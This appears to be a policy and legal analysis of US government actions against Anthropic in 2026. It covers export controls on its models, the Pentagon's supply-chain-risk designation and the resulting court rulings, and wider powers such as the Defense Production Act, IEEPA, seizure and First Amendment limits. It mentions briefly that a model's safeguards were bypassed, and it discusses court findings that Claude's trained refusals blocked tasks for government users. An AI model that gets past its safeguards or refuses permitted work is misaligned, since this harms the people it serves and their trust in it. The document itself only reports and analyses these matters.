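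A narrower theory would treat certain answers as exports. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user information needed to build a controlled cyber tool, that answer might be controlled technology. Rozenshtein finds this arguable, and it resembles the argument that a chatbot's answer can be technical data under ITAR. The theory would not cover a contract summary written for Legion's Canadian employee. To justify blocking her too, the department would have to show that the safeguards were too unreliable to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, a point on which it and Anthropic disagreed.

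Congress has also acted as if the department lacked this power. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled items when that use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The bill was still pending in the Senate when the Commerce Department issued its order. One of the bill's Senate sponsors, Dave McCormick, said BIS had "no authority to require a license" when foreigners train AI models on American chips over the internet.

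The bill is useful evidence but not proof, because Congress sometimes legislates to confirm a power an agency may already have, and McCormick was talking about chips. Still, the department would have found it awkward to explain in court why its supporters in Congress were trying to give it a power it already claimed.

### Can a rule about named countries cover the whole world?

The strongest argument for a worldwide order is that a narrower one would have been easy to evade. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a company in another country or hide his location, and Anthropic could not check nationalities. If the department had barred only users in China and Russia, it would mainly have stopped those who were honest about their location. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported ability to attack computer systems gives the government some factual basis for worrying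 about foreign military intelligence.

However, section 744.22 requires a risk involving particular countries and users, and Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses he had in mind. If the rule can justify a ban on every foreigner because any of them might pass something on to China, it has no practical limit, since foreigners could pass on most technology in the same way. On 26 June the department approved named organisations together with their foreign employees, which showed that it could make finer distinctions. It could have used such a list from the start for Mythos 5, which had few users. This would have been much harder for Fable 5, which was public, so the argument for a worldwide restriction is stronger for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5, even though Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards.

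### Questions in Congress

On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had of a military intelligence risk and whether he had followed the notice process in section 4817. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily before issuing the order.

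Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, answered some of these points at a House hearing in July, saying that no other departments had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications for export licences, but BIS doesn't need their approval to send an is-informed letter. The government can therefore impose a licence requirement with less scrutiny than it gives to applications for those licences.

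Kessler would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called the White House about Fable 5. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers thought highly of the safeguards.

Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next AI company to cooperate with the voluntary scheme for testing models before release. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not cooperate. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Kessler did not think more regulation meant more national security. He has a point, because a letter can deal with an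 urgent danger much faster than a rule. But after Kessler's reply to Bera, companies had good reason to treat the voluntary scheme as compulsory.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion sued the government on 23 June in a federal court in Washington. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its product, and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials, which American sanctions law protects from restriction.

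Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said every company building on American AI would face the same threat until policymakers set clear rules. Anthropic never challenged the order in court. HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may bring a company faster and better results than litigation. That is probably right for a company whose newest product is off the market, because even a quick lawsuit can take longer than 18 days.

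As with encryption in the 1990s, the courts never settled whether the government had acted lawfully. The Commerce Department could therefore send another AI company the same kind of letter, and that company would have no ruling to rely on.

### The November rule on chips

The Commerce Department took a more conventional approach in November 2026, when BIS published its rule on remote use of advanced chips. Exporters need a licence to send these chips to an overseas data centre if they know it will supply a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A data centre that already serves such customers has 90 days to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports. The rule does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

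BIS also extended its licence requirement for the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if they meet reporting conditions.

This rule closes part of the cloud loophole without treating every use of a remote computer as an export. It has a firmer legal basis than the June order because BIS controls a physical product, the chip, and makes permission depend on who will use it. The rule also applies to every company in the same position, and BIS asked for comments, although it put the rule into effect first. But the rule does not settle whether using an AI model over the internet is itself an export.

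The department could write a similarly general rule for models. Mayer Brown suggests defining the technical capabilities that worry the government and placing models that have them in 0Y521, a temporary category in the EAR for newly controlled items. Developers would then know in advance which models needed a licence. But the department would have to choose a threshold, and one low enough to cover Fable 5 might also cover its competitors.

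### Export controls as a threat

In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He was also a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force, responsible for the government's relationship with the laboratories. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports that Michael cited earlier limits on encryption exports and on foreigners' use of technology as precedents. Michael added that the government had other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. He said Anthropic had refused to withdraw Fable 5 after officials learned of the bypass, and it was under export controls within two hours.

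Michael went further than Kessler's legal explanation, which had defended the order as a response to the risks of spreading a particular model. The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* described Michael as promising to use such controls against companies that did not cooperate with the government. The two reasons can overlap, as when a company refuses to fix a dangerous model. But neither of the provisions that Lutnick cited makes a lack of cooperation a ground for export controls. A company that received a letter after a disagreement with officials could quote Michael in court as evidence of an improper motive, but foreigners would be unable to use its model during the case unless the judge suspended the order.

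## Can the military decide how a private company's model is used?

Before Emil Michael threatened AI companies with export controls in October, he had spent months in a contract dispute with one of them, Anthropic. Between December 2025 and March 2026, he and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses about what the armed forces could do with Claude, the company's family of models. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything lawful, but Anthropic would not give up two exclusions. The government then twice declared the company a supply-chain risk, under two different laws. One court has struck down the first declaration, and another has upheld the second.

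### How the Pentagon buys frontier models

The Pentagon gets commercial models from their developers and through contractors that build them into other products. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how this worked with Anthropic. Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic also passed an 18-month vetting process for a Top Secret facility clearance, which allowed it to support classified projects.

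In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI won agreements with the same ceiling that summer. Even the full $200 million would be small compared with the billions of dollars in revenue that Anthropic later said the dispute put at risk.

Ordinary customers access Claude remotely, but Anthropic hands over Claude Gov as a finished model, which then runs on systems the company cannot enter. Anthropic can't change the model, switch it off or see what military users ask. To update Claude Gov, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before approving.

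Anthropic therefore relied on a contract to limit military use. Its policy allowed the Pentagon to use its models for analyzing foreign intelligence and even for offensive cyber operations. The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike without a human deciding to. If the Pentagon had broken these terms, Anthropic would probably not have known.

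### The argument over "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this general policy with an AI strategy that required "any lawful use" language in every department contract for AI services.

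Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, it argued that existing law did not account for what AI can do with information about Americans, so a use could be lawful merely because Congress had not yet considered it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found these terms unacceptable.

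The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command should set the limits on military operations, and that a supplier should not add its own. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its exclusions. No commander would want to depend on such a call during an attack. However, an exception procedure is more permissive than an absolute ban, and the Pentagon could have negotiated for advance approval of particular uses.

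The disagreement worsened after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked the incident to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the incident raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon, before it took any action, that the company did not object to the use.

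### The deadline and the bans

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which can force companies to supply the government, to get Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

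Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 pm the next day, before the deadline passed, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this ban would have covered Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services to the Pentagon and rent computing power to Anthropic.

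Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. Yet that same day Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract that "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### Why two courts heard the case

Hegseth used two laws, and Congress had provided for challenges to them in different courts. Section 3252 of Title 10 is the older and narrower law. Congress passed it out of concern that suppliers could introduce counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, whose text appears in the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic challenged the designations under both laws on 9 March.

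| | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the government can protect | National security systems | Information technology that an agency uses, including through contractors |
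| Main safeguard | A written finding that milder measures won't work, and an explanation to Congress | The same written finding, and advance notice to the supplier unless the matter is urgent |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August 2026 | Lost on 25 September 2026 |

### The San Francisco rulings

Judge Lin blocked the measures on 26 March while the case continued. Her injunction neither required the Pentagon to use Claude nor stopped it from lawfully changing suppliers. It did not affect the designation under the 2018 act, which only the D.C. Circuit could review.

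Her August ruling covered the President's ban, Hegseth's ban on commercial activity and the section 3252 designation. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment. Much of her evidence came from the government's documents. Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement. Michael wrote the only analysis behind the designation, a four-page memorandum, and said in it that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The files contained no record of a supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public.

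She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. She reasoned that an adversary subverts a system covertly, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. The memorandum had warned that the company could disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not do this, which the government did not rebut. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version, but they conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

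The procedure was defective too. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary responsible for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic, and finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. Hegseth told Congress that no milder measure would work but did not discuss any. Judge Lin held that the government should also have given the company a chance to respond before acting.

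Anthropic lost one major claim, that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. It won most clearly on Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, because the government conceded that no statute authorised it. The finding about motive is easier to dispute. Anthropic refused the contract term and publicly criticised the government at almost the same time, so it is hard to tell which provoked the punishment.

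### The D.C. Circuit's majority

In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Katsas wrote the opinion, which Judge Rao joined.

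The D.C. Circuit majority decided that a company can be a supply-chain risk under the 2018 act without any bad intention, because the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, sets out the reasoning in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority read "manipulate" as arranging or controlling a product skilfully, and "deny" as declining to allow a function. It concluded that Anthropic manipulates its product and denies functions to its users by training Claude to refuse certain tasks.

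Anthropic replied that it had no kill switch. The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old models forever. They also noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. They took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail.

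This is the strongest part of the government's case, because testing can't anticipate every situation in which a model might refuse. But the same argument would apply to any developer that trains its models to refuse some requests. The example the government cited repeatedly in San Francisco was also weak. It concerned the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model. Judge Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with how the company handled the problem.

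The majority also rejected Anthropic's other arguments. It accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" rather than examine every contractor's use of Claude. It held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because the Pentagon sent its supporting materials on 19 March, considered the company's response and denied reconsideration on 3 June.

The judges agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy, but they did not think the advocacy had caused the exclusion. They relied on the timeline, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract in July 2025. Amodei published an essay calling for limits on AI weapons in January 2026, and the negotiations continued. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic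 only after he refused the contract term.

### The dissent

Judge Henderson thought Congress wrote the 2018 act to stop hostile suppliers. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it refers to intentionally subversive acts that use deception. Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly what it would not permit. Since she considered the designation outside the statute, she did not address the free speech question.

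She also said that, under the majority's reading, a supplier able and willing to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable would automatically count as a risk. Whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or face the same designation.

The statutory question is close. The majority can point out that the 2018 act refers to "any person" where section 3252 refers to "an adversary", which suggests that Congress wanted a broader law. However, the majority's definition of "manipulate" is hard to limit. A company whose accounting program stops working when the licence expires is also controlling a product to deny its use, and nobody would call that a threat to national security. Henderson's reading avoids such results, but it would leave the Pentagon without this power against a well-meaning supplier whose product might fail in combat, although the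 Pentagon could still refuse to buy that supplier's products.

The two courts disagree less about the statutes than the outcomes suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower section 3252. The courts do conflict over motive, partly because they reviewed different measures. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term could explain why the Pentagon excluded it as a supplier, but not why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude or why an arms manufacturer should stop using it for civilian work. The contract dispute probably caused the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and anger at Anthropic's public statements probably broadened the punishment.

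### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

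Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* on 20 November that the full D.C. Circuit would probably agree to rehear Anthropic's case, since it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, and a rehearing would not mean that Anthropic wins. The designation stays in force unless the court intervenes. The government had also appealed against Judge Lin's March injunction, but both sides asked for that appeal to wait until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

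### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon with AI. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. The memo is poor evidence of what the safety layer does, because he was describing a competitor on the day his own company lost its largest government customers.

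The January strategy is a better guide to what the Pentagon expects. It applies to all AI suppliers, so Google and xAI would also have to accept "any lawful use" in new contracts unless the Pentagon made an exception. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit.

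Accepting the clause may not remove every restriction. A developer could agree to all lawful uses and still deliver a model that refuses some tasks because of its training. The Pentagon might tolerate this as long as the refusals caused no trouble. But under the D.C. Circuit's reading, such a model could also make its developer a supply-chain risk, regardless of the contract's terms.

### What the removal cost

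Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars and its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100%. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's claim that the designation has already cost it billions. But Amodei said publicly that the "vast majority" of customers would be "unaffected", a statement the D.C. Circuit quoted in its April order (reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). These accounts are partly compatible, because the estimate assumed that Hegseth's ban on commercial activity and the President's order would both take effect, and Judge Lin blocked them. The government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring.

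Much of the harm to contractors came from not knowing what the rules prohibited. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner stopped using Claude for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members had lost contracts and had to redesign products containing Claude.

*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that government lawyers later described the section 3252 designation much more narrowly. They said contractors could keep using Claude for other customers, and could even use it as a general tool to write software for a military system. Mayer Brown explains that under the 2018 act, contractors must check a federal database for new exclusion orders at least every three months and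 investigate whether an order affects their products. Dropping a supplier is often easier than tracing every use of its software. After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider removing Anthropic's products entirely.

The government's own losses are harder to estimate, because they are mostly staff time and interrupted work. The Treasury and the State Department stopped using Claude within days. The agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile told its teams to pause projects that used Anthropic's models. The Pentagon had to find and test replacements. Meanwhile, other officials wanted more of the company's technology. The National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos in April, according to press reports in the court record.

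### Refusing to buy and forcing a sale

The Pentagon did not compel Anthropic to do anything with Claude. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, and the company kept its exclusions on use and the right to sell to everyone else. Judge Lin ruled against the government on almost every point but accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. The power to stop buying from a company is weaker than the power to order it to hand over a model on the government's terms.

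The designation went further than an ordinary decision to buy elsewhere, because it also restricted what contractors could use in Pentagon work. Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity would have gone further still. If the courts had allowed it, the Pentagon could have threatened a company's civilian business to win a dispute about military terms, and few companies could have resisted for long.

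The result is mixed evidence for the weak version of the claim that state control is inevitable. The government did not get Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, but it could turn to companies that had agreed to its terms. It could do without Anthropic because several developers had comparable models. If a single company were far ahead, the Pentagon would have to accept that company's conditions, use a weaker model or try to force the company to supply the better one.

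Anthropic could also afford to refuse because most of its customers were civilian. The threat of a designation could be enough to make a start-up that builds AI only for the armed forces accept the military's terms for how its model is used.

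## What other powers could the government use, and what limits them?

Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February 2026 but excluded the company from Pentagon work instead. The act is one of several laws that a president could still try to use against an AI company. To control frontier AI, officials would need power over model weights, the staff who build the models, or the training runs that produce new ones. Existing American laws cover some of these, but Congress wrote none of those laws for AI.

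### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950 to increase production for the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three parts that remain. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and fill them before other orders. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains general provisions, including one on voluntary agreements with industry. The original act also let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A president therefore cannot use the act to take over a company.

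The first Trump administration and the Biden administration both used the act during the COVID-19 pandemic, including to prioritize vaccine contracts. A company that wilfully refuses a priority order commits a crime, but the maximum penalty is only a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

It is less clear what the Pentagon could have ordered from Anthropic. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that Hegseth threatened to force the company to tailor its model to the military's needs. Lawfare points out that the government might demand the existing Claude without the contract's limits on use, or require Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its safety restrictions. It is uncertain whether the act can compel a company to supply something it does not already make.

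The Commerce Department's regulations generally let a supplier reject a priority order if it does not supply the item or if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that it has never supplied a version of Claude without safety restrictions, and that its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are regular terms. The government could answer that Anthropic already trains special models for national security customers, and that "terms of sale" means matters such as price and delivery. The government's case is much stronger if it orders an existing model than if it orders a retrained one.

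An order for computing power would avoid the dispute about retraining. The president could require a cloud company to serve a government project first, since the company already sells that service, and if the project were large enough, private training runs would have to wait. To control how chips are distributed in the civilian market, he would have to find that they are scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that he could not otherwise meet defence needs without significant disruption to civilian supply. The act gives him no comparable power over people. It provides for a pool of executives who volunteer for government service, but it does not let him conscript engineers.

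The Defense Production Act also lets the government demand information, inspect records and take sworn testimony. President Biden relied on this power in his 2023 order requiring AI developers to report to the government, and a future president could try to do the same.

Recent uses of the Defense Production Act have mostly involved funding. In October 2026 the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million for oil refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). The Pentagon has requested about $30.4 billion under the act for the 2027 fiscal year. The government could also use such funding for secure data centres and attach conditions to it.

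A president could use voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act to help AI companies agree on security standards, although any company could decline to join. In a memorandum of 11 June 2026 on munitions and supply chains, President Trump found that conditions existed "which may pose a direct threat to the national defense", as The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* reported. The act requires this finding before competing companies can make joint plans with protection from antitrust law.

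### An expiry date of 11 December

Most of the act will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it. Congress set that date in a stopgap funding bill (Congressional Record, 2026), which President Trump signed, according to the American Public Power Association. On 30 November, Trapnell (2026) wrote in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that Congress had only a handful of working days left to pass another stopgap bill. The White House had reportedly suggested funding the government until 31 March, while some Democrats preferred February. The next stopgap bill could extend the act again, but wouldn't do so automatically.

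A short lapse in the Defense Production Act would cause limited damage. The act last lapsed in October and November 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies could not award new priority contracts or add priority to existing ones, but could arguably still place orders under contracts that already had it. The provision on voluntary agreements does not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

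A bill in the House of Representatives would renew the act until September 2031 but restrict priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but the Senate had no matching bill by mid-August. The restriction might not help AI companies much, because the president himself declares national emergencies.

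### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Presidents have used IEEPA mainly for sanctions, but also to keep the EAR in force from 2001 to 2018, after the statute authorizing them had lapsed.

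IEEPA could cover sales of weights abroad, foreign investment in a developer and some foreign use of American computers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule under IEEPA that would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report those who trained certain powerful models.

The president would have much less power over an American company that trains a model in Texas for American customers. He might cite the company's foreign shareholders, because IEEPA covers "any interest" in property. But directing an American company's research because a foreign fund owned 2% of it would stretch that language considerably. IEEPA allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States, and only from foreigners involved in the hostilities or attack.

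Congress also protected "informational materials", such as books and films, from most IEEPA restrictions. Federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok in 2020. An AI company could argue that a chatbot's answers qualify, as Legion LegalTech did when it sued over the June export order. Courts may also read the rest of the law narrowly. The Supreme Court held in February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, even though it lets the president "regulate" imports.

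### Why private research is not secret by default

Classification protects the government's own secrets. Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, officials may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, and only if they expect its release to damage national security. A company that discovers a dangerous training method with its own money can therefore publish it, unless another law, such as an export control, forbids this. Employees with security clearances must protect the secrets they receive from the government, but not everything their employer invents. Nuclear weapons information is the main exception, because Congress made even private work on it secret from the start.

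If the Pentagon pays a company to train a model on intelligence reports, officials can classify the resulting weights and require staff clearances and a secure data centre. This gives them no control over the company's commercial model. Officials can also classify their own test results, so a developer might learn that its model had failed a government test and be unable to tell its customers why.

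Patent secrecy orders can cover private research, but only if it is described in a patent application. An order could block publication of a new training method, and the inventor could claim compensation for the damage. It would not give the government a model's weights or stop a training run.

### A new law on the model of the Atomic Energy Act

Congress could go much further than these powers allow. A law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act could forbid large training runs without a licence, place dangerous weights in government custody and make certain research secret from the moment of discovery. It could also require security checks for staff.

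An international agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues shows how strict the thresholds might be. It would ban new training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations in total, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect small companies as well as the largest developers. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, four times the proposed limit.

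The proposed limits are meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. A law aimed at military security might set quite different limits. The proposal also calls for legal bans on some AI research, and inspectors would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. An American ban on research would be much harder to defend in court than a limit on training runs, because it would restrict what scientists may investigate and tell each other.

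Government ownership would also cost far more than it did in 1946, because private companies own the weights of today's frontier models. The Atomic Energy Act promised to compensate private owners of fissionable material, but the government's own wartime project had produced most of the important material.

### Seizure and just compensation

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation". Governments mostly use this power, called eminent domain, to acquire land for roads, railways and public buildings, but it also applies to other property. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government has to pay when it takes farmers' raisins. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), it held that the Constitution can protect trade secrets as property. Model weights that a company keeps secret would probably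 qualify for that protection.

Compensation normally equals market value. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) described Anthropic in February as a $380 billion company. That valuation is now more than nine months old, and a court would need a new one, but it is still more than twelve times what the Pentagon requested for the entire Defense Production Act programme in 2027. The government would have to buy several such companies to control frontier AI in the United States.

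The government could try to pay less by taking only a copy of the weights. Anthropic would lose less because it could keep selling Claude. The loss would be hard to calculate, though, because developers rarely sell frontier weights outright. The copy would also soon fall behind newer models. The government would need skilled staff to improve it, and Anthropic's employees could refuse to work on it.

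Regulating a developer is much cheaper than buying it. Courts seldom require compensation when a rule only reduces the value of a business, so the government could probably delay a model's release without paying for the lost sales. A government that mainly wants to keep a model away from certain users therefore has little financial reason to buy the developer.

### The steel seizure case

The president would need legal authority to take over an AI company, even if the government could afford to buy it. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The steel companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had exceeded his power. Congress had not authorised the seizure, and in 1947 it had rejected a proposal to let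 presidents seize companies in labour disputes.

Justice Jackson agreed with the result and wrote a separate opinion that later courts have relied on heavily. He argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has done, and distinguished three categories.

| What Congress has done | The president's power | A possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the action | At its strongest | A priority order for a model the company already sells |
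| Neither authorised nor forbidden it | Uncertain, in a "zone of twilight" | An order to delay a release, with no statute behind it |
| Expressly or implicitly opposed it | At its "lowest ebb" | Use of IEEPA to confiscate an American developer |

A president who seized an AI company without statutory authority would probably lose in court. Congress let the requisition power in the Defense Production Act expire, which suggests that it did not want presidents to keep it. The government could argue that Congress only thought the power unnecessary in 1953, which would put the seizure in the "zone of twilight", where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The government could also stress the danger of the technology, but Truman lost after making a similar argument, that a steel shortage would endanger soldiers in Korea.

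Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which is still in force, lets the president take over a plant or other facility if its owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. The government must pay for using the facility. The law covers articles whose purchase Congress has authorised exclusively for the military, so it might apply to a model built only for the Pentagon. It is a poor fit for a general-purpose model with millions of civilian users.

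### Are model weights speech?

A licensing law would be cheaper than seizure, but requiring developers to get permission to publish their weights could conflict with the First Amendment. Vagle argues that a licensing system should include free speech protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

Courts have treated source code as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are different because they work mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law against sending dangerous weights would regulate what they do rather than what they express. Another Lawfare essay argues instead that language models have a clear claim to protection as "pure speech"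 because they are made from human expression, though it accepts that this is contestable.

Rozenshtein's argument is more convincing for most frontier models, since people don't read a model's weights to learn what the company thinks. It is weaker when researchers publish weights so that others can study how a model works. A court might therefore protect some publications of weights and not others.

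If a court treated weights as fully protected speech and the law as a restriction on their content, the government would need to show a compelling interest and a narrowly designed rule. If the law addressed only what the weights can do, the test would be easier, but the government would still have to show that the danger was real and that the rule did not restrict much more speech than necessary. Under either test, evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon might be enough, but a general reference to national security might not be.

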